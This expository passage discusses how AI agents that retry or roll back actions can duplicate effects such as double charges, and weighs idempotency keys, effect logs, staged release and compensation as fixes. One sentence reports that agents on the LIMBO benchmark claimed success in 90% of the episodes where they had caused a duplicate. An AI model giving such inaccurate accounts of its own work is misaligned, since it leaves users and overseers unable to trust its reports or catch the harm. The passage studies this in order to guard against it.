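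Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on LIMBO, a benchmark that simulates services such as billing, email and software deployment. When a request had succeeded but the reply was missing, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the effect in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%.

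An agent can't rule out charging a customer twice by checking for the first payment before it retries. If it finds no payment, the request may be lost or just late, and the agent can't tell which. To be sure of finishing the job when a request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again, and if the first request then arrives, the customer pays twice. Waiting before resending works if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services do.

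A unique key prevents a duplicate when the agent sends the same key with the original request and the retry, because the service then carries out only one of them. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, and the agents used the keys without further prompting. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or had changed the key when it retried. A restored agent is especially likely to change the key, so the harness should store keys outside the state that it rolls back. Users can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, since agents in LIMBO claimed success in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused one.

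Where a service doesn't accept keys, designers have three other options. One is an effect log, which records each outside action somewhere that rollback doesn't touch. Zheng and colleagues propose that when a restored agent repeats an action, the harness should return the recorded result instead of carrying it out again. If the new action differs in substance, for example because it has a different recipient, the harness should block it until someone explicitly approves a new branch of the run. They have not built this system. A log also can't show whether an unanswered request succeeded. In UndoBench, a method that kept its own journal of calls but couldn't query the services still caused duplicates in 52% of trials.

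Wang and colleagues' system, Cordon, uses staged release: it collects an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. Until then, the agent can roll back freely because no action has been sent. This works for an email that can wait an hour, but not for a search or a booking whose result the agent needs for its next step.

Compensation is a new action that offsets one already taken, such as a refund for a double charge. Planarian, another system that Wang and colleagues describe, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. But a compensating action can fail, and it doesn't always restore the original situation. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Nothing really compensates for a mistaken email, since a correction only adds a second message.
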